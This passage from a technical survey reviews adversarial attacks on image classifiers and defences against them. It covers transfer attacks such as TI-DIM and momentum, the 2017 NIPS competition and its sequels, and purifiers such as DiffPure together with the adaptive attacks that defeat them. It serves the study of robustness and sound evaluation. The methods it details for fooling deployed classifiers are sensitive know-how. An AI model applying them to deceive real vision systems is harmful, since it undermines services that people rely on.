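Kannan and colleagues found a stronger transfer attack in March 2018. They used a surrogate that had been adversarially trained with a multi-step attack. An iterative attack on this surrogate, aimed at random labels, lowered the worst-case accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suggested that perturbations from models trained this way transfer better, which would explain why the original tests had missed the weakness.

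A larger drop followed without any adversarially trained surrogate. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from maps of the picture regions that most influence a model's answer. Standard models relied on similar regions, but defended models relied on different ones. They reasoned that an attack fitted too closely to the surrogate's regions would miss those of a defended target. Their attack therefore looks for one perturbation that works on many copies of the picture, each shifted by a few pixels:

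maximise Σ wᵢⱼ · J(θ, Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the picture by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are larger for smaller shifts. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, but small shifts barely change a convolutional network's loss, so Dong and colleagues computed the gradient once, on the unshifted picture, and blurred it with a 15 by 15 grid of weights before taking the sign. The blur can be added to almost any gradient attack. Their strongest version, TI-DIM, adds it to DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient computation.

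They attacked four standard models together at a budget of 16/255, using 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition. The table gives the share of perturbed pictures that each ensemble-trained model misclassified.

| Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Iterative with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| DIM | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| TI-DIM | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

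Mistakes the model already made on clean images account for little of this. FGSM from a single Inception v3 surrogate produced only 7.0% error on IncRes-v2ens, so the model probably misclassified few of these images before the attack. The competition's organizers had deliberately chosen images that were easy to classify.

Unfamiliar surrogates don't explain it either. IncRes-v2ens had trained on perturbations from a standard Inception ResNet v2. When Dong and colleagues used that architecture as their only surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 10.2% of pictures and TI-DIM on 59.5%. The model had learned to resist one-step perturbations from this kind of surrogate, but not TI-DIM's. In terms of the generalisation bound, TI-DIM was too far from the attacks used in training.

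The blurring helped mainly against defended models. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it raised DIM's success rate from 13.0% to 37.4% on IncRes-v2ens, but only from 73.8% to 75.2% on a standard Inception v4, where Dong and colleagues used a smaller grid. The difference fits their explanation about image regions, but it also fits a simpler one, that these defended models are more sensitive to smooth perturbations. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

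In their April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues reported that an attack by Wu and colleagues had cut the accuracy of IncRes-v2ens to 22% at 16/255. They said ensemble training still gave some protection, but considered it superseded by multi-step adversarial training, which researchers had by then scaled to ImageNet.

### The 2017 models as later targets

The three trained models were public, so attack researchers could use them as ready-made "defended" targets. High success against them is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kannan and colleagues had already shown with direct attacks that an ensemble-trained model misclassifies almost every picture when the attacker can inspect it. A transfer attack that fools these models may do much worse against a model whose training removed more of those errors.

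The models are also of limited use for comparing later attacks. TI-DIM had already reached success rates of 78% to 85%, so a later attack could improve by at most 22 percentage points, and differences between strong attacks shrink as success rates approach 100%.

Averages over several defences can count the same model more than once. Dong and colleagues reported a mean success rate of 82% over eight defences. Three of the eight were the ensemble-trained models, and a fourth was IncRes-v2ens with randomly resized and padded inputs. At least half of the defences therefore used models from one family, all trained on one-step perturbations.

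Researchers who reuse the same targets can also tune their attacks to them. Dong and colleagues chose the shape and size of their blurring grid by measuring success on some of the defences in their final results. The design of the attack therefore depended on the targets' outputs, although each image was made without them. The effect was probably small here, since success levelled off once the grid reached 15 by 15, but it could build up as researchers tune successive attacks on the same three models.

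The label "defended" can cover models with very different levels of robustness. As late as 2023, *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues) listed "ensemble schemes" among state-of-the-art adversarial training methods. A success rate against a defended target therefore means little unless the paper also gives the target's accuracy under direct attack at the same budget.

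## The NeurIPS competition and its successors, 2017 to 2021

The ensemble-trained model IncRes-v2ens was also the baseline defence in a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS (now NeurIPS) conference. When researchers test their own defence, a good result may only mean that the attack was weak. The competition tested independent teams' attacks and defences against each other, so both sides had a reason to try hard.

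### Rules and scoring

The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describes tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret pictures, then ran every defence on the altered pictures. The final round in October 2017 had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

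An attack program received the pictures, a perturbation budget and, in the targeted track, a target label for each picture, but it could not query the defences. The organisers split the pictures into batches of 100 and drew each batch's budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They clipped any larger perturbations to that budget. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, so attackers had to choose between using more surrogate models and running more iterations.

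The score of an untargeted attack a was

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [ d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k ]

where D is the set of defences, N the number of pictures, and the bracket counts 1 when defence d mislabels the altered version of picture I_k. A targeted attack scored only when the defence returned the chosen label. A defence's score was its average accuracy over the attacks from both tracks. The organisers left out programs that failed on any input when they scored the other side, and the published raw scores imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences counted.

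An attack program that fooled only its own surrogate models would have earned few points against 105 unknown defences, so success depended mainly on transfer. But attackers could also guess which public models the defenders would build on, and attack those directly. Tramèr and colleagues made this easier by releasing IncRes-v2ens after the first development round.

### The winning attack

A team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL won both attack tracks with the method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). It adds a running total of past gradients, g, to the ordinary iterative attack:

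gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating the total. TSAIL took ten steps of size ε/10 and set μ to 1, so that early gradients counted as much as late ones. Gradient components that keep the same sign from step to step add up, while those that keep changing sign cancel out. The team argued that the resulting steadier direction is less likely to overfit the surrogate.

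TSAIL computed gradients on eight surrogates at once by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Four of the surrogates were standard models, one had ordinary adversarial training, and three were the ensemble-trained models from Tramèr and colleagues.

TSAIL's untargeted attack scored 78.2%, against 34.6% for the best baseline, FGSM. Sangxia Huang's second-placed entry scored 77.7% without momentum, by averaging gradients over randomly distorted copies of the picture, so momentum alone does not explain the gap. The fourth-placed team trained a network to produce perturbations directly and scored 76.9%, taking 76 seconds per batch compared with TSAIL's 423. All three teams attacked ensembles of public models.

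Huang's own tests at 16/255 suggest how much guessing the right models helped. His attack fooled IncRes-v2ens, one of his surrogates, on 87.4% of pictures, and the other two ensemble-trained models, which he had held out, on 62.8% and 58.1%.

Guessing which models defenders would use mattered even more in the targeted track. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it attacked the public models it thought most likely to be used. The winning score of 40.2% therefore reflects how many defenders used those models more than how well targeted attacks transfer. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence.

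### The leading defences

TSAIL also won the defence track, with a purifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) started with a denoiser trained in the usual way, to make the cleaned picture match the original pixel by pixel. It removed much of the perturbation but did little to improve accuracy under the stronger attacks, because the small errors it left grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until they were almost as disruptive as the full perturbation.

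Their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) compares what the classifier computes from the two pictures instead:

L = ‖ f_l(x̂) − f_l(x) ‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoiser's output, and f_l is the activation of a late layer l of the classifier. Training changes only the denoiser, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it.

An undefended Inception v3 classified 41.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly under perturbations transferred from Inception v4 at a budget of 16/255. The pixel-by-pixel denoiser raised this to 55.7%, ensemble adversarial training reached 62.0%, and HGD reached 72.2%. HGD lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 76.7% to 76.2%. Yet HGD's denoised pictures differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked pictures did. HGD works partly by adding a perturbation that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer.

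These tests used FGSM and a four-step iterative attack, both weaker than the best competition entries. Liao and colleagues also tested what they called white-box attacks, but they computed them on the classifier without the denoiser and conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct word. The results therefore do not cover an attacker who knows about the denoiser, and later attackers with full access defeated it. For the competition, the team trained a denoiser for each of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged the logits.

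The second-placed team, iyswim, needed no training. It placed two random steps in front of IncRes-v2ens:

1. Enlarge the picture from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels on each side.
2. Place it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331 pixels. A picture enlarged to 310 by 310 can go in 22 × 22 = 484 positions.

The team averaged the classifier's answers over 30 random versions of each picture, some of them mirrored. They reasoned that iterative attacks fit the exact arrangement of pixels that the surrogate receives, so a small change of scale or position should disrupt them. These steps raised IncRes-v2ens's score from 77.3% to 92.4%. Part of that gain was peculiar to the competition, because many attackers had fitted their perturbations to a copy of IncRes-v2ens without knowing about the random steps.

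Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth, put a simple smoothing filter in front of several adversarially trained models. In his tests, perturbations computed on four such models fooled the ensemble of those four on every picture without the filter and on 39.4% with it. The filter made almost no difference to a standard Inception v4.

### Averages and worst cases

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its most damaging attack |
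|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (HGD) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim (random resizing and padding) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko (Berdibekov's smoothing filter) | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| IncRes-v2ens alone (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages are high partly because they include many weak attacks, and because a targeted attack that does not transfer often leaves the correct label in place. But the last column shows that at least one submitted attack made the winning defence wrong on 88% of pictures, even though the budget averaged only about 10/255. The 24th-placed defence would have won if the ranking had used this measure.

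An attacker who could not query a defence would not have known which of the 145 attacks to use against it. But each worst-case figure comes from a single program run on the whole set of images, unlike the upper bound in the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues.

Average scores also made the attacks look more effective than they were against the toughest defences. TSAIL's winning entry fooled the defence that resisted it best on 13.6% of images. Huang's entry had the best worst-case result of any attack, at 34.1%.

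### Rematches on the 2017 defences

The 2017 teams published their code, so later attackers could test their attacks on the winning defences. The DIM attack from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), combined with momentum, was tested under the competition's budgets against the top three defences and three public classifiers. It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's attack. TSAIL had used the three public classifiers as surrogates, so the 66.4% is not a pure transfer rate.

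The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 was a direct sequel, run by the security contest GeekPwn with two of the 2017 organisers. It kept the three tracks and the ban on queries but fixed the budget at 32/255 and allowed only one second per picture. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe the entries that won both attack tracks. The table gives the success rates they measured at 32/255 on the 1,000 public development pictures from 2017.

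| Attack | NASNet (standard model) | HGD | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Untargeted: TSAIL's 2017 attack, seven steps | 92.9% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Untargeted: trained perturbation network | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Targeted: TSAIL's 2017 attack, ten steps | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Targeted: blurred gradients and random resizing | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

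For the untargeted track, Sharma and colleagues used a perturbation network of the kind that had placed fourth in 2017. It had been trained for budgets up to 16/255, and they doubled its output. The time limit barely affects such a network because all the heavy computation happens before the contest. Sharma and colleagues did not report results at 16/255, so readers cannot separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the better attack in the table.

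The targeted results contradict the lesson of 2017. TSAIL's attack failed to transfer even with 1,000 steps, so more computing time would not have helped. Blurring the gradient before each step produced substantial transfer in only ten steps. Sharma and colleagues could not explain why blurring worked so well. Dong and colleagues published much the same operation the next year as their translation-invariant attack. The NASNet results are the clearest evidence of transfer, because HGD and the random-resizing defence both contained models that the attackers had used as surrogates.

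The perturbation network also tended to make classifiers output "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the picture showed, which a defender could exploit. Sharma and colleagues programmed their defence to return its second-ranked label whenever the top-ranked one was "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy against their own attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%, and the defence placed third. Preparing for one particular rival can evidently help in a contest without making a classifier more robust in general.

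According to GeekPwn (2018), the iyswim team made Amazon's celebrity recognition identify the host of the live event, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger during that event. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or the size of the perturbation, so this one reported success does not show how often the attack works.

### Contests with different measures

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge let an attack submit up to 1,000 queries to the target model for each image being altered and see the label each time, so it did not measure query-free transfer (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). The score was the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model, rather than the share of images fooled within a fixed perturbation limit. Its scores and rankings therefore cannot be compared with those of 2017.

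Brendel and colleagues chose this format because they considered defence against transfer "much simpler" than defence against attacks fitted to one model, and said the 2017 competition had shown that ensemble adversarial training was effective against transfer. The scores do little to support that claim, since the plain ensemble-trained model finished 56th and the leaders had added other protection. The format may have affected which defences did well. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), by the runner-up in the targeted attack track, most winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training, and denoisers were "notably absent".

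*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest at CVPR, a computer vision conference, that again used hidden targets. The contest set no perturbation budget. In the final, a picture counted only if it fooled the target and a majority of five people judged that its meaning had not changed. Pictures that looked better earned more points. The target models had classified all 15,000 original pictures correctly, so clean error did not affect the score.

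In the first two stages, teams uploaded altered pictures and received automatic scores that included their success rate. About one hundred teams made 3,007 submissions, or about 30 each. These scores were far less informative than querying a model about single pictures, but teams could use them to tune their methods to the targets. In the final, the organisers ran the teams' code on 5,000 private pictures.

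Even without a perturbation budget, four of the top five teams used per-pixel perturbations, random input changes and blurred gradients. The winners tried budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 in turn and stopped when a second set of eight models, separate from the surrogates, gave the correct label a probability below 1%. This let them use small changes where those were enough. The fourth-placed team allowed up to 32/255 on every picture and had a 95.5% success rate in the final, but lost to teams whose pictures looked better.

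### The 1,000 pictures and the 16/255 limit

The 2017 competition still shapes how researchers test transfer attacks. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues use the 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" pictures that the organisers released to entrants as a development set. Their untargeted attacks take ten steps with a budget of 16/255, which they call common practice. TSAIL's momentum attack is the default starting point for most of the methods they compare, and HGD is one of their five defences. With a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the momentum attack fools HGD on 17.9% of pictures, while GRA, a later gradient attack, fools it on 73.6%.

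Kurakin and colleagues had used the 16/255 limit in 2016, before the competition. In the competition, it was the largest of four equally likely budgets. Later papers often report results at this limit alone, which gives higher success rates than the original mixture would. The second-placed team in 2021 warned that changes of this size can spoil a picture's appearance, and critics have since questioned whether they are imperceptible.

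The organisers collected new pictures, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This helps explain why the set is easy to classify. Inception v3 misclassifies 3.1% of the development set, compared with 22.0% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues. For standard models, errors on unmodified pictures therefore add little to attack success rates on this set.

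The long use of the competition's 1,000 public images creates another problem. The organisers released them so that teams could tune their programs, and kept 5,000 others secret for the final scores. Huang, for example, chose his step sizes and surrogates by trial and error on the public set. Researchers who now both tune and score their attacks on the public images no longer have the protection against overfitting that the secret set provided.

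## Removing perturbations before classification, 2017 to 2026

The two leading defences in the 2017 competition, HGD and random resizing, changed each picture before the classifier processed it. Researchers call such a step a purifier when it tries to remove the perturbation. Adding a purifier usually doesn't require retraining the classifier.

An attack is blind if the attacker ignores the purifier when computing the perturbation, and adaptive if the attacker accounts for it. Early papers often drew conclusions about adaptive attacks from tests of blind ones. Resistance to blind attacks is not enough even against transfer attackers, who cannot inspect the target. Many purifiers are public, and an attacker who suspects that a service uses one can compute the perturbation through a similar purifier.

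### Compression, coarser colours and smoothing

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily, which can erase a small perturbation. A lower quality setting removes more of the perturbation but also removes more detail from the picture.

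Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. With 3 bits, only eight levels remain, about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. If the original values are spread evenly and a perturbation raises them all by 8, about 78% stay at the same level and 22% jump by 36, so the average change is still 8. Rounding therefore breaks up the perturbation's exact pattern, but the perturbation can still push a classifier's output in the direction the attacker wants if the classifier adds up many small changes.

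A smoothing filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, often a 5-by-5 pixel square. Averaging cancels out changes that alternate from pixel to pixel, but not those that cover a wider area.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG and bit-depth reduction on ImageNet, along with random cropping and two methods that rebuild the picture. One of these, total variance minimisation, keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the picture z that minimises

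‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the values the method keeps and 0 elsewhere, and TV(z) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. The result stays close to the kept values but has little fine variation. The other method, image quilting, replaces 5-by-5-pixel patches with similar patches from a database of one million clean ones.

Guo and colleagues computed four kinds of attack on a ResNet-50 and then placed each purifier in front of the same network. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops gave the correct label for 40% to 60% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 76% of clean ones. Total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Retraining the network on transformed pictures, which the attacker's copy had not been trained on, improved the results further, and the best defence then eliminated 90% of attacks.

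They argued that these purifiers would be hard to circumvent because they are random and have no usable gradient. But the attacker in these tests did not know about the purifier, so the results provide little evidence for or against that argument.

### Learned purifiers

A learned purifier is usually a neural network trained on pairs of perturbed and clean pictures. For a clean picture x and its perturbed version x′, a purifier called DISCO minimises

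‖ x − P(x′) ‖₁

where P(x′) is the purifier's output. NRP, short for neural representation purifier, compares a network's internal features instead, as HGD does. Its developers made the training perturbations without labels, by pushing the features of a picture as far as possible from their original values.

PixelDefend needs no perturbed pictures for training. It uses a generative model to estimate how probable a picture is, and adjusts the pixels within a fixed limit to make the picture more probable.

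Purifiers trained on one kind of attack may fail on another. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained a network to move perturbed pictures towards their clean originals in small steps. They trained one version on PGD perturbations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then attacked the classifier with APGD, a variant of PGD, without taking the purifier into account. With this version, accuracy was 92.1% when they limited the change to each pixel, but 16.4% when they limited the overall size of the perturbation instead. With a purifier that relied on random noise, accuracy was about 89% in both tests.

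### Diffusion purification

That purifier was DiffPure, published in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. DiffPure works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise z to the submitted picture x′ until it reaches a chosen noise level t*:

   x_t* = √ᾱ_t* · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ_t*) · z

2. Estimate the noise that remains and remove a little of it, repeating until t reaches 0:

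   xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ] + σₜ · z

3. Give the result to the classifier.

The fixed values αₜ set how much noise each step involves, and ᾱₜ is their product up to step t. The network ε_θ estimates the noise, and σₜ controls how much fresh noise each reverse step adds.

For example, if ᾱ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 in size, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times as large. The more noise DiffPure adds, the harder it is to distinguish a perturbed picture from a clean one. But the noise also hides real detail, which the diffusion model has to fill in from what it learned in training.

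Collaert and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their blind attacker had full access to the classifier but ignored the purifier. Their adaptive attacker used DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The table gives the average accuracy at each noise level.

| DiffPure noise level t* | Clean pictures | Blind PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
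| 50 | 93.5% | 91.1% | 17.8% |
| 80 | 91.6% | 90.4% | 35.3% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 39.7% |
| 130 | 87.0% | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| 150 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 41.7% |

The best noise level depends on the attack. Against blind PGD, the lightest noise gave the highest accuracy, because stronger noise damaged the images more than the attack did. Against DiffHammer, raising the level from 50 to 100 more than doubled accuracy, but going beyond 130 lowered accuracy on clean images without further improving accuracy under attack.

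### Adaptive attacks in 2018

Two papers from early 2018 showed that the blind tests had established little. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from how the defence is built. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

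Their method for purifiers without a usable gradient relies on the fact that a purifier g is supposed to leave a picture nearly unchanged. The attacker runs the purifier normally when computing the classifier's answer, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For random purifiers, they averaged the gradient over many random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Their targeted attacks on the purifiers of Guo and colleagues reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% while changing pixel values by an average of about 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale.

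Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, avoided the gradient problem in another way. Their attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the defended system's outputs. It moves the picture a distance δ in a random direction v and then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

gradient ≈ [ J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ] · v / (2δ)

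They used SPSA against JPEG and PixelDefend, and ordinary gradients against HGD and random resizing. The table compares each defence's accuracy under its original kind of test with its accuracy under attacks computed on the whole defended system.

| Defence | Pictures and budget | Original kind of test | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
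| HGD | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |

Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend to 9% with a different method, so the low figure is unlikely to be a quirk of one attack.

Uesato and colleagues explained why the original tests were misleading. An attack computed on the undefended classifier can always fool that classifier but fail on the defended system, because the attack doesn't account for the purifier. High accuracy in such a test shows only that the two systems have different weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues still considered HGD real progress against attackers who have no access to the model.

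Their attacks also needed more access than a transfer attacker has. SPSA requires querying the defended system many times per image, and the methods of Athalye and colleagues require the classifier's parameters. The 2018 results refuted claims of general robustness, but they did not show how well a purifier protects a hidden system against an informed attacker who cannot query it.

### The same purifiers under blind and adaptive attacks

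Diffusion purifiers seemed to withstand adaptive attacks until researchers improved the attacks. Collaert and colleagues compared several purifiers in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier. GDMP adds guidance that keeps the purified image close to the submitted one, while ADBM trains its diffusion model on perturbed images. The table shows average accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The adaptive tests used random samples of 512 images.

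| Purifier | Clean pictures | Blind PGD | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.04% | – | – |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 71.7% | 40.6% |
| GDMP | 92.4% | 91.5% | 73.2% | 33.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 89.1% | 65.3% | 32.4% |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, random noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 74.0% | 43.1% |

Blind PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while DiffHammer lowered it by 49 points. An evaluation that stopped at BPDA would have reported 71.7% accuracy. BPDA assumes that the purifier barely changes the picture, which fits DiffPure poorly. DiffHammer computes exact gradients through a shorter version of purification and concentrates on the random runs it can exploit.

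The version of FlowPure trained on PGD perturbations had the best accuracy under blind PGD but almost none under DiffHammer. Collaert and colleagues attributed the low accuracy under DiffHammer to this version's lack of randomness, which lets an attacker follow its gradients precisely. They concluded that none of the purifiers gives meaningful protection against an attacker with full access, and argued that research should pay more attention to blind attackers, whom they consider more realistic.

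Randomness also makes the success rate harder to interpret. When Collaert and colleagues submitted each clean picture to DiffPure ten times, at least one of the ten answers was wrong for 26.3% of the pictures, although the average error rate was 10.0%. Under blind PGD, that share was 27.8%. An attacker who can resubmit a picture and needs only one mistake may therefore succeed without any perturbation.

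### From one public purifier to eight others

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested a partly informed attacker, who knows that the target uses a purifier but not which one, and who cannot query the target. They computed perturbations through one public purifier, then submitted the pictures to eight others.

The surrogate purifier was DDIM, a diffusion method that can skip steps. It removed the noise in three steps, which made its gradient practical to compute. The attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with 40 steps of 1/255. Before each step, it passes the picture through DDIM and the classifier five times, with fresh noise each time, and averages the loss. It keeps the picture with the highest average loss.

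Wang, Zheng and colleagues used 500 pictures from the 2017 competition's development set. Their targets included two smoothing methods, JPEG compression at quality 20, and five diffusion purifiers. The table compares PGD on the classifier alone with PGDTransfer. The last column shows how often PGDTransfer produced a chosen label at the larger budget.

| Target purifier | Clean error | PGD on the classifier alone, 4/255 | PGDTransfer, 4/255 | Targeted PGDTransfer, 16/255 |
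|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 87.6% | 93.0% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 96.6% |

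Their main result, an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255, includes attacks on the classifier without a purifier. The average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. At 8/255, the lowest success rate against any purifier was 97.0%, and at 16/255 every untargeted attack succeeded. Image degradation cannot explain most of these successes, because the main result used a small perturbation budget and targeted attacks also had high success rates.

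The clean errors are puzzling, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues said they used only pictures that every system classified correctly. Perhaps they applied that rule only to the classifier without a purifier. If all the clean errors in the table also count as successful attacks, the clean-error equation from the first section lowers the average success rate over the eight purifiers only slightly, to about 78%. The correction matters more for PGD on the classifier alone, where DiffPure's 6.0% falls to about 1%, which would mean DiffPure stopped almost all of those blind attacks.

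The result does not depend on one unusual attack. DiffAttack, an earlier method that also used the DDIM surrogate, averaged 76.8%. Using one random run instead of averaging over five lowered success against DiffPure from 63.6% to 49.0%. BPDA with the same surrogate reached only 15.8% against DiffPure.

The choice of surrogate purifier mattered even more. Perturbations computed through a mean filter always fooled the mean-filter target but succeeded against DiffPure on only 7.4% of pictures, not much above its error rate on clean pictures. Perturbations that survived DDIM usually survived the simple filters too. An attacker who doesn't know the target's purifier should therefore compute the attack through a strong one.

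Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to weaknesses that purifiers share because they all have the same purpose. To support this, they added random noise to pictures and mapped where each purifier's output remained sensitive to it. The similarity between maps was positive for every pair of purifiers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated maps can also have positive similarity. Each map labels every location +1, 0 or −1. If 80% of the labels in each of two unrelated maps are −1 and the rest are +1, the expected similarity is 0.36.

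A simpler possible explanation is that every purifier is designed to preserve what a picture shows, so a perturbation that resembles real picture content will pass through most purifiers and fool the classifier.

The study's main limit is that the surrogate and the target always used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker knew everything about the target except its purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifier's effect. They point out that sharing a classifier does not guarantee success, as the results with the mean-filter surrogate showed. But those results do not establish that the attack would work if the classifiers differed.

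Their other experiments suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on the shared classifier. Ordinary PGD perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled three undefended classifiers with other architectures on only 2.8% of pictures on average. Perturbations computed through DDIM may transfer better, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not change the purifier and the classifier at the same time. The 80.4% rate therefore applies to a company that puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier, and is much weaker evidence about a service whose classifier is also private.

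### Costs and remaining protection

Purification lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, especially when the classes are harder to tell apart. Collaert and colleagues found that DiffPure lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10, but from 80.7% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Learned purifiers can avoid this loss. The FlowPure version trained on PGD slightly raised clean accuracy on both datasets, but it was also the version that adaptive attacks defeated most easily.

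Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much purifiers change clean ImageNet pictures. DiffPure's pixel-difference score corresponds to a typical change of about 14 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than the maximum of 8 that an 8/255 attack allows. For their own learned purifier, MAEP, the change was about 5. Chen and Lu argue that diffusion models pull unfamiliar pictures towards their training data, which can make photographs with unusual colours harder to classify correctly. Their comparison covers only attackers who do not adapt to the purifier.

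Diffusion also takes much longer. On one graphics card, the CIFAR classifier processed 64 pictures in about 0.01 seconds alone, 1.33 seconds with DiffPure and 3.18 seconds with GDMP. These pictures are much smaller than the photographs people upload to online services. JPEG and smoothing add little computation, but total variance minimisation is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every picture, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains. PGDTransfer took 2.3 minutes per picture, which is easily practical for an attacker with a few chosen pictures.

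JPEG compression and smoothing take little compute and stop some attacks by blind attackers who use small perturbations. A learned purifier can stop more of these attacks with little loss of accuracy, provided that the perturbations resemble those it was trained on. DiffPure handles a wider range of blind attacks, and at 4/255 it also stopped about a third of the attacks computed through DDIM by an attacker who had the same classifier. At 8/255, 97.8% of those attacks succeeded. A company that relies on DiffPure against informed attackers therefore also has to keep its classifier private or use one that is harder to fool.

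## Adversarially trained targets, 2018 to 2026

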